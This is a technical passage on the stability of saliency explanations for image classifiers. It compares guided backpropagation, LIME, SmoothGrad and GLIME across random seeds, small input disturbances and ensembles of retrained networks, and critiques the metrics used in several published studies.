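Experiments with the plain gradient are consistent with the direction of both bounds. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, then smoothed their maps using 100 noisy copies of each image and a noise level of 15%. Smoothing made the two networks' maps more alike, though they were still mostly different. Their structural similarity rose from 0.163 to 0.227, and the overlap between their 500 highest-ranked pixels rose from 0.061 to 0.122.

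Neither the theorems nor these experiments cover GBP. The theorems concern the true gradient and integrated gradients, and GBP changes the gradient at every ReLU. Smoothing plausibly makes GBP maps from different networks more similar too, but the theorems don't establish the $1/\sigma$ rate for GBP.

### LIME's own controls

Using more superpixels gives a LIME map finer detail, but each superpixel then has a smaller effect, which is harder to separate from random error. Suppose LIME fits its linear model to 1,000 equally weighted copies, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each coefficient then has a random error of about 0.006. If the neck is one superpixel with an effect of 0.1, the effect is 16 times the error. If ten superpixels share that effect equally, each has an effect of only 0.01, less than twice the error. Some will look important and others irrelevant by chance,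 so the neck will look speckled.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of this setting with the Insertion score, which measures how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-ranked pixels are added to a blank image. Changing the number of superpixels made the score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed. Those scores were averaged over 1,735 images, which mostly cancels out differences between seeds, so the seed may still matter for a single map.

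The kernel width sets how much weight LIME gives to copies with few patches removed. It does not directly affect how similar neighbouring patches are. With 60 patches and the default width of 0.25, 1,000 random copies have such similar weights that they give the fit about as much data as 960 equally weighted copies. At a width of 0.1, that number drops to about 380. Narrowing the kernel therefore tends to make the coefficients noisier, while widening it beyond the default changes little. Bansal and colleagues left the width at its default, so their study gives no evidence about the effect of changing it.

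### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that one form of LIME gives the same result as SmoothGrad on average. Their version, C-LIME, has no patches or bins. It draws copies $a$ of the input from a Gaussian distribution centred on $x$ with covariance $\Sigma$, and fits a linear model with equal weights and no penalty. SmoothGrad averages the true gradient over the same distribution. With unlimited copies, both converge to

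$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

For C-LIME, this is the ordinary formula for a least-squares slope, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which states that for Gaussian inputs

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

The lemma applies only to functions without jumps, such as ReLU networks. It doesn't apply to decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere even though their output changes. Adding an L2 penalty is less of a problem, because if the noise is equal and independent for all features, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and preserves the ranking.

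Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on three tabular datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, and found that the two methods nearly matched with as few as 100 copies. A 224 × 224 colour photograph, however, has 150,528 values, so an unpenalised linear fit needs more copies than that to determine its coefficients. SmoothGrad gets a derivative for every pixel from each copy.

The result doesn't extend to GBP because Stein's lemma applies to the true gradient, which GBP doesn't compute. In the two-input network at $x = (2, 1)$, with a noise standard deviation of 1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge to (−0.54, 2.50), while smoothed GBP converges to (0.98, 0.98). Averaging can't restore the negative signal from $h_2$, because the guided rule blocks it in every noisy copy.

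Superpixel LIME fails the conditions for other reasons. It switches patches on and off instead of adding Gaussian noise, and a typical copy is missing half the photograph, so the copies are not centred on the original. It also weights the copies by their proximity to the original. On the two-input network, it gave (−1, 2) with equal weights and about (0, 3) with the default weights, and neither matches SmoothGrad's result.

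A result about input stability partly carries over to GBP. Agarwal and colleagues show that averaging any bounded map over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits how fast the map can change with the input, and that this limit is proportional to $1/\sigma$. GBP maps of a fixed ReLU network are bounded, so the result applies to smoothed GBP. The dependence on $\sigma$ is correct, but the constant in their bound seems too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at zero, while the bound allows only $0.5/\sigma$.

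### Choosing the amount of smoothing

The right amount of smoothing depends on the question. Large patches are enough to show whether the network used the bird or the reeds, but checking for a thin watermark requires a sharp map. The following procedure bases the choice on more than how the maps look.

1. Choose the coarsest resolution that can answer the question, and pool GBP to LIME's patches for any comparison of texture. Keep the unpooled GBP map as well, since a small but important detail can disappear in a patch total.

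2. Compute GBP at noise levels of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20%. Check that the network still classifies most of the noisy copies as "heron". If it doesn't, the average mixes in explanations of other predictions.

3. Score each map with a measure that involves the model, such as infidelity, using the same perturbations throughout. GBP has no natural scale for this, so multiply each map by the constant that gives it the lowest infidelity. If several noise levels score about equally well, take the lowest.

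4. Set the number of copies by computing two maps from separate batches of noise. If they differ by more than the differences you want to interpret, increase the number.

5. For LIME, try about half and twice the default number of patches. Use more copies with the finer segmentation, and report $R^2$ each time. Change the kernel width only to change how heavily altered copies count, and never to make the picture look smoother.

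6. Make these choices on a separate set of photographs, then keep the settings fixed. Muzellec and colleagues do this for their low-pass filter, choosing the cut-off for each network and method on training images by a score based on inserting and deleting pixels. Such scores may favour smooth maps, because deleting a connected region can hide an object more effectively than deleting scattered pixels, so it is worth checking the choice with a second kind of perturbation.

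## Repeating the explanation and disturbing the image

Guided backpropagation (GBP) has no random step, so a fixed network gives the same map every time for the same image. LIME draws new, randomly altered copies of the image on every run, so two runs can rank the patches differently. A slight change to the photograph can change either map, and GBP's perfect repeatability doesn't show how much its map would change.

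### Why a new seed changes a LIME map

By default, the LIME package leaves the random seed unset and uses NumPy's random state, so two ordinary runs use different altered copies of the photograph. For example, suppose each run explains the two-input network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, at $x = (2, 1)$ by fitting an unpenalised linear model to the original input and just two altered copies.

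| Run | Switches in the three rows | LIME map |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| B | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | (−2, 3) |
| C | (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Fitting all four possible copies with equal weights gives (−1, 2). The network has no randomness, and each run fits its own rows exactly. The maps differ because the effect of one input depends on the other, so each map depends on which combinations the run happens to include. If the two effects were additive, all three runs would return the same map.

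In a photograph with many patches, these interactions show up as residuals of the linear fit. If the residuals have a standard deviation $\tau$, all $n$ copies count equally and $n$ is much larger than the number of patches, then each coefficient varies between seeds with a variance of about

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{4\tau^2}{n}$$

Using four times as many copies halves the random error. How many copies are enough depends on how close the coefficients are. With $\tau = 0.1$, a run needs about 2,200 copies to put two patches in the right order 95% of the time if their true coefficients differ by 0.01, and about 220,000 if they differ by 0.001. A heron photograph may have dozens of patches of sky and water with coefficients near zero, and their order will almost always change between runs.

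The approximation underestimates the random error when there are few copies. With DEEL's default of 150 copies and a photograph divided into 60 patches, an unpenalised fit has 61 unknowns. Each coefficient then has a random error of about 0.02, three times the error with 1,000 copies.

The segmentation can also vary between runs, because quickshift takes a random seed. Tan and colleagues fixed that seed so that every run used the same patches, and Lindl and colleagues kept the segmentation constant. Their figures therefore exclude this variation, which a user who runs the code twice may see.

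### When almost every copy has a weight of zero

*GLIME*'s argument about tiny weights doesn't apply to LIME's official defaults, as an earlier section showed, but it does apply to the paper's own experiments. Tan and colleagues used L2 (straight-line) distance and kept the kernel width at 0.25.

Under their formula, each missing patch divides a copy's weight by about 9 million. A copy that lacks 30 of 60 patches has a weight below $10^{-200}$, compared with 0.50 under the cosine distance. The original photograph is then the only row that counts for much, and the intercept fits it. What remains is approximately

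$$\beta_j \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i:\, z_{ij} = 0} \pi_i \left(f(x) - f(x_i)\right)$$

where the sum covers the copies that lack patch $j$. The copy with the fewest missing patches outweighs nearly all the others combined. Among 16,384 random copies of a photograph with 60 patches, that copy lacks about 15. Those 15 patches all get nearly the same coefficient, and the rest get far smaller ones. The map then shows little more than which patches one lucky copy was missing, and a new seed produces a different lucky copy.

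The experiments roughly fit this account. Giving all copies equal weight made LIME clearly more stable at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Removing the penalty helped only a little, which suggests that it is not the main cause of the instability. Without the penalty, the fit still depends on very few copies.

DEEL's documentation warns about the same problem and advises users to adapt the kernel width to the size of the input, since otherwise all the similarities end up close to zero. Readers need to know both the distance metric and the kernel width to assess a claim that LIME is unstable.

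### A score of 0.4 and a score of 0.889

Tan and colleagues show one photograph for which two LIME runs have a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 copies. Their average over 100 photographs was about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies. Lindl and colleagues report a much higher agreement between runs, 0.889.

| | Tan and colleagues | Lindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet18 | InceptionV3 |
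| Images | 100 from ImageNet | 100 from ImageNet |
| Runs per image | 10, same patches | 10, same patches |
| Distance and width | L2, 0.25 | LIME's defaults (cosine, 0.25) |
| Copies per run | More than 2,000 | LIME's default (1,000) |
| Measure | Jaccard index of the top 20 patches | Kendall's W on ten patches |
| Average score | About 0.4 | 0.889 |

The study with fewer copies found more agreement, so the number of copies can't explain the gap. The measure and the distance probably explain most of it.

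*Kendall's W* measures how far several rankings agree. If $m$ runs each rank the same $n$ patches, and $R_j$ is the total of patch $j$'s ranks over the runs, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W equals 1 if every run gives the same order. For ten runs, a W of 0.889 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 between pairs of runs. But Lindl and colleagues computed it only on the ten patches with the largest absolute mean weight across the runs, which tend to be the easiest to rank. W also doesn't show whether each run would have picked those ten by itself.

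Suppose a photograph has ten patches with clearly separated positive effects and 50 with no effect. Every run puts the ten in the same order, so W is 1. The top 20 of each run contains those ten and ten others picked by chance. Two such lists share about 12 patches, which gives a Jaccard index of $12/28 = 0.43$. The same runs would therefore score very well on one paper's measure and poorly on the other's.

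Two lists of 20 patches chosen at random have a Jaccard index of about 0.2 if there are 60 patches to choose from, and about 0.33 if there are 40. If the photographs in *GLIME* had around 40 patches, the number its text uses in one example, then 0.4 is hardly better than chance, which is roughly what the formula above would predict.

Another result in *GLIME* shows roughly how LIME scores on the top-20 measure when the weights don't vanish. GLIME-Binomial, a variant explained below, behaves almost exactly like LIME with equal weights when the kernel width is 5. With 1,024 copies, its average Jaccard index was 0.661, so two lists share about 16 of their 20 patches, compared with about 11 at an index of 0.4. Since the cosine distance also gives fairly equal weights, 0.66 is probably a better guide than 0.4 to LIME with default settings. The 0.661 comes from a different network than the 0.889,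 so the reconciliation is only approximate.

Bansal and colleagues tested how the random seed affects LIME's maps on 1,735 ImageNet images. They compared the map for one seed with the maps for four others, using 50 patches from SLIC, another segmentation algorithm. The similarities were well below 1, and doubling the number of copies from 500 to 1,000 also changed the maps. One of their three measures, a correlation between histograms of edge directions, stayed high. They attribute this to the patch borders, which appear in every map regardless of the coefficients. A stability score that is sensitive to outlines can therefore make LIME look more stable than it is.

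### Realistic fills and stability

The 0.889 comes from a study that mainly examined how to fill in the missing patches. Lindl and colleagues compared ordinary LIME with two methods that use inpainting models. LILI, their generative method from the band-aid example, uses LaMa, while the earlier LIME-G uses an older model, DeepFill. For both, they extended the painted area 5 pixels beyond each missing patch to hide leftover edges of the removed object.

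The Fréchet inception distance measured realism by comparing the network features of altered images with those of real ones. A lower distance indicates more realistic images.

| Method | Fréchet distance | Mean Kendall's W | Standard deviation of W | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean-colour fill | 30.5 | 0.889 | 0.080 | 4.4 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | 0.109 | 12.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | 0.184 | 9.0 |

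As far as the reported set-up shows, the distances come from copies made without the 5-pixel extension. Neither inpainting method was more stable than LIME. Only LILI can serve as a test of realism, because it made the copies more realistic, whereas LIME-G's copies were further from real images than flat patches of mean colour. LILI's stability was slightly lower than LIME's.

Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, ordinary LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour, whereas an inpainting model's fill depends on what else is missing, so when the neck is switched off, that area can look different in each copy. Second, the extended masks overlap, so removing one patch also alters its neighbours. Both effects would make the network's output less additive in the switches, leading to larger residuals and more variation between seeds.

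Some of this extra variation may come from using a better test. If a heron's neck covers two patches, the inpainting model might reconstruct the neck whenever one patch remains, so the neck disappears only when both are removed. That interaction is a real effect of the removal. LILI also did somewhat better on a quality score based on whether the network still recognises the class when the photograph is cropped to the highlighted region. LILI averaged −1.73 and LIME −1.63, where lower is better, but scores varied between images by far more than this difference.

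A LILI map takes 12.4 seconds. In that time, ordinary LIME could process about 2.8 times as many copies, which would reduce its random error by about 40%.

### What greater stability costs

The simplest way to reduce the random error is to draw more copies. At 4.4 seconds per 1,000 copies, a run with 16,000 takes about 70 seconds and has a quarter of the random error of a run with 1,000. Averaging 16 separate runs of 1,000 on the same patches takes about as long, and the spread between the runs also gives an error bar for each patch. A user can then see that the neck ranks above the water in every run, while the order of two patches of reeds changes from run to run.

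Fixing LIME's random seed takes no extra effort, but it only makes the result repeatable. The map still contains the random error, which no longer shows up as differences between repeated runs.

S-LIME uses a hypothesis test to decide how many perturbed copies of the image a stable ranking needs. According to Tan and colleagues, this substantially increases computing time. The test adds copies only when the ranking is still uncertain, but patches with nearly equal effects will still need many copies because small differences are hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

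GLIME moves the proximity weights into the sampling. Instead of drawing copies evenly and then giving most of them tiny weights, GLIME-Binomial draws nearby copies more often and counts them all equally. Each patch stays on with probability

$$P(z_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With unlimited copies, this has the same solution as LIME under the L2 distance. Tan and colleagues claim that it converges exponentially faster. They prove this by comparing two upper bounds on the number of copies, and LIME's bound has a factor that grows exponentially with the number of patches. The theorem gives that factor as $2^{8d}$, while the version proved in the appendix has $2^{4d}$. Two upper bounds can't establish how many copies LIME really needs, though the experiments do show a large difference at narrow widths.

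Those experiments need some care as well. The table gives the top-20 Jaccard index with 1,024 copies.

| Kernel width | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

At a width of 0.25, the formula switches a given patch off about once in 9 million draws. With 1,024 copies and 60 patches, almost every run would contain only unaltered photographs. All the coefficients would then be equal, and code that breaks ties in a fixed order would return the same list every time. The index was 0.952 with 128 copies, not exactly 1, so the code may not follow the formula exactly. Even so, 0.998 is weak evidence of a good explanation, and an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would score even higher.

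GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching patches off. It was very stable at every width, but like SmoothGrad, it measures the effect of small changes rather than the effect of removing a patch. That may be what some users need, but it isn't a more stable estimate of what LIME measures. Ten participants rated how well explanations matched their own understanding of correctly classified images, and GLIME scored 3.37 out of 5 against LIME's 2.96. These ratings measure plausibility, and a map can be plausible without reflecting the network.

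ALIME weights the copies by their distance from the original in the feature space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. This requires a second trained network, and the weights can still become very small when the copies are far from the original.

BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, lets the user add prior beliefs about the coefficients. A prior reduces the variation between seeds because it is the same in every run. If the prior is as precise as the samples, the standard deviation between seeds halves and the map moves halfway towards the prior. A sufficiently precise prior would give a perfectly stable map that does not depend on the network. LIME's own ridge penalty acts as a prior centred on zero for every coefficient.

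DLIME removes the sampling. It clusters the training data, picks the cluster nearest to the input and fits the linear model to the examples in it. Its explanations, like those of GBP, therefore do not vary between seeds. Tan and colleagues warn that the linear model may approximate the network poorly near the input, because even the nearest cluster may be far from it. DLIME also needs the training data and works on raw features, which suits tables better than photographs.

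Reducing the seed's influence doesn't make the maps depend less on the fill. When Tan and colleagues tried six fills with more than 2,000 copies, pairs of maps agreed on the most important patch less than 70% of the time.

### A small change to the photograph

Input stability needs a measure that works for both methods. *Average sensitivity* works like max-sensitivity, but takes the mean change in the map over nearby inputs instead of the largest:

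$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\|y - x\| \le r}\left[\|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|\right]$$

The average change is easier to estimate from a few samples than the maximum, but it can hide a rare jump. If one neighbour in a hundred changes the map by 2 and the others don't change it, the average is 0.02 and the maximum is 2. Both measures also depend on the units of the map. Multiplying every GBP value by ten multiplies its measured sensitivity by ten, so comparing GBP with LIME requires dividing each method's sensitivity by the size of its original map.

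The two-input network outputs 1.9 at both (0.9, 1) and (1.1, 1), so a reader would expect the explanation to be much the same for the two inputs.

| Method | Map at (0.9, 1) | Map at (1.1, 1) | Change in the map | Change relative to the first map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| LIME, equal weights | (0, 1.9) | (−0.1, 2.0) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| GBP | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

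Between the two points, $x_1$ becomes larger than $x_2$, and the second hidden unit switches on. The gradient changes completely because it describes the slope at the input. GBP gets a perfect score only because the guided rule blocks the new unit's negative signal, so its map leaves out the only path that changed. That map matches the true slopes at (0.9, 1) but not at (1.1, 1), where raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

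LIME's steadiness has a better justification. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output from 1.9 to −0.9 at the first point and to −1.1 at the second, and the map reflects that small difference. More generally, with equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient settles at the difference between two average outputs. If altering the photograph changes the network's output on every masked copy by at most $\delta$, each average changes by at most $\delta$ and each coefficient by at most $2\delta$. The gradient and GBP have no such limit, because a slope can change sharply while the output barely changes.

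GBP isn't always stable. Changing the sign of the second hidden unit's output weight gives $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The same move now changes both the GBP map and the gradient from (1, 1) to (3, −1), while LIME goes from (1.8, 0.1) to (2.3, 0). The guided rule only blocks the effect of units that lower the output. A large network also has units that raise it, so these examples don't predict which method will be more stable on photographs. In the comparison in a later section, GBP's average sensitivity was 1.67 and LIME's was 0.90.

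### What earlier tests of input stability measured

Published tests on photographs are less useful here than their titles suggest. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to 1,735 images and compared the maps before and after, but only for the plain gradient. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged below 0.03, which means their maps of the clean and noisy images were almost uncorrelated.

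The result shows how much input stability depends on the network, so a comparison of GBP and LIME on one network may not hold for another, particularly one trained to resist small disturbances. Such training seems to affect LIME less, at least for changes of seed. Bansal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did not give consistently steadier LIME maps, and suggest that these networks resist changes to single pixels but not the masking of whole patches.

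Sriram and Conati measured the "sensitivity" of LIME and GBP by randomising layers of the network, not by changing the photograph. A large change in the map is a good sign in that test, but usually a bad one when slight noise has been added to the photograph.

Their paper also lists correlations of −0.4 (Spearman) and −0.39 (Pearson) between the overall sensitivity scores of GBP and LIME, with one score per method for each of five network architectures. The negative sign means only that LIME tended to score low on architectures where GBP scored high. With five architectures, chance alone gives a Spearman correlation at least as far from zero as −0.4 about half the time. These correlations are not evidence about input stability or about how similar the two methods' maps are.

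### Separating the disturbance from the seed

The second test would mix LIME's two kinds of instability if the original photograph and the noisy one got different seeds, because part of the difference between their maps would come from the seed. GBP doesn't depend on a seed, so the comparison would be unfair to LIME.

One way to separate the effect of the disturbance from LIME's random sampling is to use the same patches, and hide the same combinations of them, for both photographs. Most of the sampling error then affects both maps equally and cancels. Another is to measure the variation between seeds and subtract it. Suppose two runs on the unchanged photograph have a root-mean-square difference of 0.05, and a run on the original differs from a run on the noisy copy by 0.06. The disturbance itself accounts for about $\sqrt{0.06^2 - 0.05^2} = 0.033$, roughly half of the measured difference.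 This assumes independent seeds and about the same random error for both photographs.

Keeping the patches fixed tests the network and the linear fit. In practice, LIME users let the software segment each photograph afresh, and slight noise can move the patch borders. The test is therefore worth running both ways, with the maps compared pixel by pixel in the second version because the patches no longer correspond. If the map is stable with fixed patches but unstable with new ones, the segmentation is causing the instability, and drawing more copies won't help.

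The disturbance should also leave the network's output nearly unchanged. For the heron, this means discarding noisy copies that noticeably change the class score, and checking the logit as well as the probability. If the photograph is shifted three pixels to the left, a good map shifts with it, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count that as instability unless the user first shifts the map back. The resulting error would be much larger for GBP, whose lines are thin, than for LIME, whose patches are dozens of pixels wide.

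## Sampling explanations across several models

The tests so far used one fixed network. A developer who retrains the heron classifier from different random starting weights may get the same accuracy but a different map. Even guided backpropagation (GBP) maps can vary from one training run to the next. The tests now need to measure agreement across explanations sampled from these networks.

### Getting several versions of a model

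The most direct way to get several models is a deep ensemble, in which the developer trains the same design from different random starting weights, so five versions require five training runs.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It keeps dropout on after training, when software normally switches it off, so each pass sets a different random set of activations to zero and gives a slightly different output and saliency map. DropConnect does the same with individual weights.

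Flipout trains a network in which each weight has a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread. Every pass draws new weights. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\theta(W)\,\|\,P(W)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{W \sim q_\theta}\left[\log P(y \mid x, W)\right]$$

where $q_\theta(W)$ is the learned distribution of the weights and $P(W)$ is a prior chosen in advance. The first term keeps the two distributions close, and the second rewards a good fit to the data.

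The spread under dropout depends on the dropout rate $p$, which the user chooses. Software usually divides the surviving activations by $1-p$ to keep their average unchanged, so one unit's contribution has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 0.33 at a rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. The spread also depends on where the dropout layers are. If dropout acts only on the dense layers at the end, all versions share the same convolutional layers. Those layers largely determine which parts of the photograph appear in a GBP map, so the maps are almost bound to agree closely.

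Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, call the resulting spread "explanation uncertainty". They distinguish it from explaining a prediction's uncertainty, which means finding the parts of the input that make the model unsure.

### The mean, the standard deviation and the CV

If version $t$ of the model gives a pixel the attribution $a_t$, the three summaries over $T$ versions are

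$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (a_t - \mu)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Computing the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation (CV) at every pixel gives a map of each. For an ensemble, the mean GBP map equals the GBP map of the average logit, because no ReLU combines signals from separate networks. The same holds for LIME, apart from sampling error, because its coefficients are additive.

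The methods can react differently to the same ensemble, as the two-input network shows. Suppose three training runs produce $y = h_1 - c\,h_2$ with $c$ equal to 1, 2 and 3. At $x = (2, 1)$, their outputs are 2, 1 and 0. LIME has no sampling error here because it uses all four possible copies, which are weighted equally.

| Method | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 3$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
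| Plain gradient | (0, 2) | (−1, 3) | (−2, 4) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| LIME | (0.5, 1.5) | (−1, 2) | (−2.5, 2.5) | (1.22, 0.41) |
| GBP | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

GBP blocks the negative signal at $h_2$ whatever its size, so the three maps agree perfectly even though the networks' outputs differ. The gradient and LIME both reflect the difference. A low spread in GBP maps can therefore mean either that the networks work similarly or that GBP omits the part in which they differ.

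### The 2024 study of explanation uncertainty

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combined all four sampling methods with several explanation methods. For images they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and FER+, a set of faces labelled with eight expressions. Their network was a small convolutional network with three blocks of convolution, batch normalisation and max-pooling, followed by two dense layers. On these images they compared GBP only with integrated gradients, and left out LIME because of the computation it requires.

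They illustrate the spread with single images. For a CIFAR-10 truck, the mean GBP map was brighter on the relevant pixels than the mean integrated gradients map, and its standard-deviation map was darker. A surprised face from FER+ gave a similar result under all four sampling methods. They conclude that GBP explanations agree more and deserve more confidence.

The computation LIME needs is a weak reason to leave it out of those illustrations, because ten LIME maps of one truck take about 10,000 queries, a fifth of the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. It is a better reason to leave LIME out of the quality scores, which needed maps for whole classes of images.

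Those scores came from two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the class-score curve, where a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from a noisy image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better. The table below averages the study's class-by-class scores for the mean maps, and each cell lists GBP first and integrated gradients second.

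| Sampling method | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion | FER+ insertion | FER+ deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.537 / 0.547 | 0.554 / 0.606 | 0.296 / 0.343 | 0.333 / 0.364 |
| Dropout | 0.551 / 0.582 | 0.320 / 0.368 | 0.399 / 0.421 | 0.293 / 0.311 |
| DropConnect | 0.585 / 0.594 | 0.310 / 0.365 | 0.209 / 0.305 | 0.256 / 0.239 |
| Flipout | 0.586 / 0.598 | 0.301 / 0.334 | 0.328 / 0.369 | 0.271 / 0.308 |

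GBP does better on deletion in seven of the eight comparisons, and integrated gradients do better on insertion in all eight, so the scores don't show that the method with higher agreement also gives better explanations. Some of the FER+ curves are also odd. With Flipout, the class score rose as supposedly relevant pixels were removed, which Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro attribute to poor predictions on a difficult dataset.

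They also ran both tests with pixels ordered by standard deviation instead of by mean. For GBP and the CIFAR-10 ensemble, insertion averages 0.534 and deletion 0.540, almost the same as with the mean map. This is probably because larger attributions also vary more, so the two maps highlight many of the same pixels. A bright spot in a standard-deviation map is therefore not enough reason to distrust that pixel.

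Another test on FER+ explained the correct expression instead of the one the network predicted. This changed the integrated gradients maps slightly and the GBP maps less. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that averaging many samples hides the change, or that most samples predicted the correct expression anyway. Another explanation is that GBP maps depend only weakly on the class, as Nie et al. and Sixt et al. found on ImageNet. That could also raise GBP's agreement in the main experiment, because two versions of the network could predict different expressions and still produce nearly the same map.

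### The comparison with LIME

Only the experiment on California Housing compares GBP with LIME. A network of four dense layers predicts house prices from eight features, such as location, age and median income. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro show bar charts for one data point, with the mean attribution as the bar and the standard deviation as an error bar.

LIME's mean values were generally lower than GBP's, which the study interprets as a sign of less agreement. LIME's CV was also slightly higher for several features, especially with the ensemble and DropConnect. GBP had raised values for a couple of features, but less so. The study appeared at a CVPR workshop in 2025, and its abstract reports low uncertainty for GBP.

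The inference from the mean values doesn't work, because GBP values and LIME coefficients have different units. Suppose LIME gives a feature a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and GBP gives it a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. LIME's mean is a hundredth of GBP's, but its values agree more closely relative to their size, with a standard deviation that is 10% of the mean, compared with 30% for GBP.

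A low mean suggests disagreement if positive and negative values have cancelled. This can be checked for each method separately by dividing the absolute value of the mean by the mean of the absolute values. The result is 1 if every version gives the feature the same sign, and close to 0 if the values mostly cancel.

### Where the CV breaks down

The CV has no units, so it is better than the mean for comparing methods, but it becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. If five networks give a patch of sky the values 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation 0.17 and the CV 8.6. A neck with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 has a CV of only 0.2, although its standard deviation is about twelve times as large. A CV map of a photograph can therefore be brightest in the regions that matter least.

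A negative mean also makes the CV negative. A mean of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a CV of −0.2, which would rank as more certain than a perfect 0. Dividing the standard deviation by the absolute value of the mean fixes this.

Taking absolute values of the attributions before computing the coefficient of variation (CV) hides disagreement about sign. If two networks give a pixel the values 1 and −1, both become 1, and the CV falls from infinity to zero. Normally distributed noise with mean zero gets a CV of about 0.76 after this step, which looks like moderate agreement.

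The 2024 paper's formula for the standard deviation is another reason for doubt, because it lacks the square root. As printed, it gives the variance, and dividing the variance by the mean gives a number that depends on the units. Suppose a feature's attribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 when prices are in units of $100,000. The correct coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.2, but the printed formula gives 0.02. With prices in dollars, the CV is still 0.2, but the printed formula gives 2,000.

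The printed formula can also change the order of features within one method. A feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 has a CV of 0.2, while one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05 has a CV of 0.5. The printed formula gives 0.04 for the first and 0.025 for the second, which reverses their order. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro use the same expression correctly as a variance elsewhere in the paper, so a misprint seems more likely than a wrong calculation, but only the code behind the charts can confirm this.

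### Two sources of spread in LIME

Even with a correct CV, the comparison would still be unfair to LIME, because LIME maps vary with the random seed as well as the network, while GBP maps vary only with the network.

The law of total variance separates the two. Let $a$ be a LIME coefficient from a random run on a random network $m$, $\mu_m$ its average over many runs on that network, and $\mu$ its average over all networks. Each value deviates from the overall average in two steps:

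$$a - \mu = (a - \mu_m) + (\mu_m - \mu)$$

Squaring this and averaging gives the variance. The cross term vanishes because the first deviation averages to zero within every network, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid m)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m)$$

The first term is the seed variance, averaged over the networks, and the second is the variance between networks. Averaging $r$ independent runs on each network divides only the first term by $r$. GBP has no seed variance, so its first term is zero.

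The following values are invented. They assume a seed variance of 0.04 and a between-network variance of 0.02.

| What the user computes | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One LIME run per network | 0.04 + 0.02 | 0.245 |
| Ten averaged LIME runs per network | 0.004 + 0.02 | 0.155 |
| Between-network variance alone | 0.02 | 0.141 |

With one run per network, LIME's standard deviation is 73% higher than disagreement between the networks alone would produce. A GBP map with the same mean and between-network variance would have a standard deviation of 0.141 and would look more consistent. The slightly higher CVs on California Housing could come entirely from this effect, or they could reflect a real difference between the methods. A single data point without repeated runs isn't enough to tell which.

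The spread of repeated runs within each network gives an estimate of the seed variance. The between-network variance is then the variance of the network averages minus the seed variance divided by the number of runs. For example, if the network averages have a variance of 0.024 and the seed variance is 0.04 with ten runs per network, the between-network variance is 0.024 − 0.04/10 = 0.02.

With two runs per network, each using an independent seed, the covariance between the first and second runs across networks directly estimates the between-network variance, because the two runs share only the network. With few networks, this estimate can be negative, in which case the between-network variance can't be distinguished from zero with these data.

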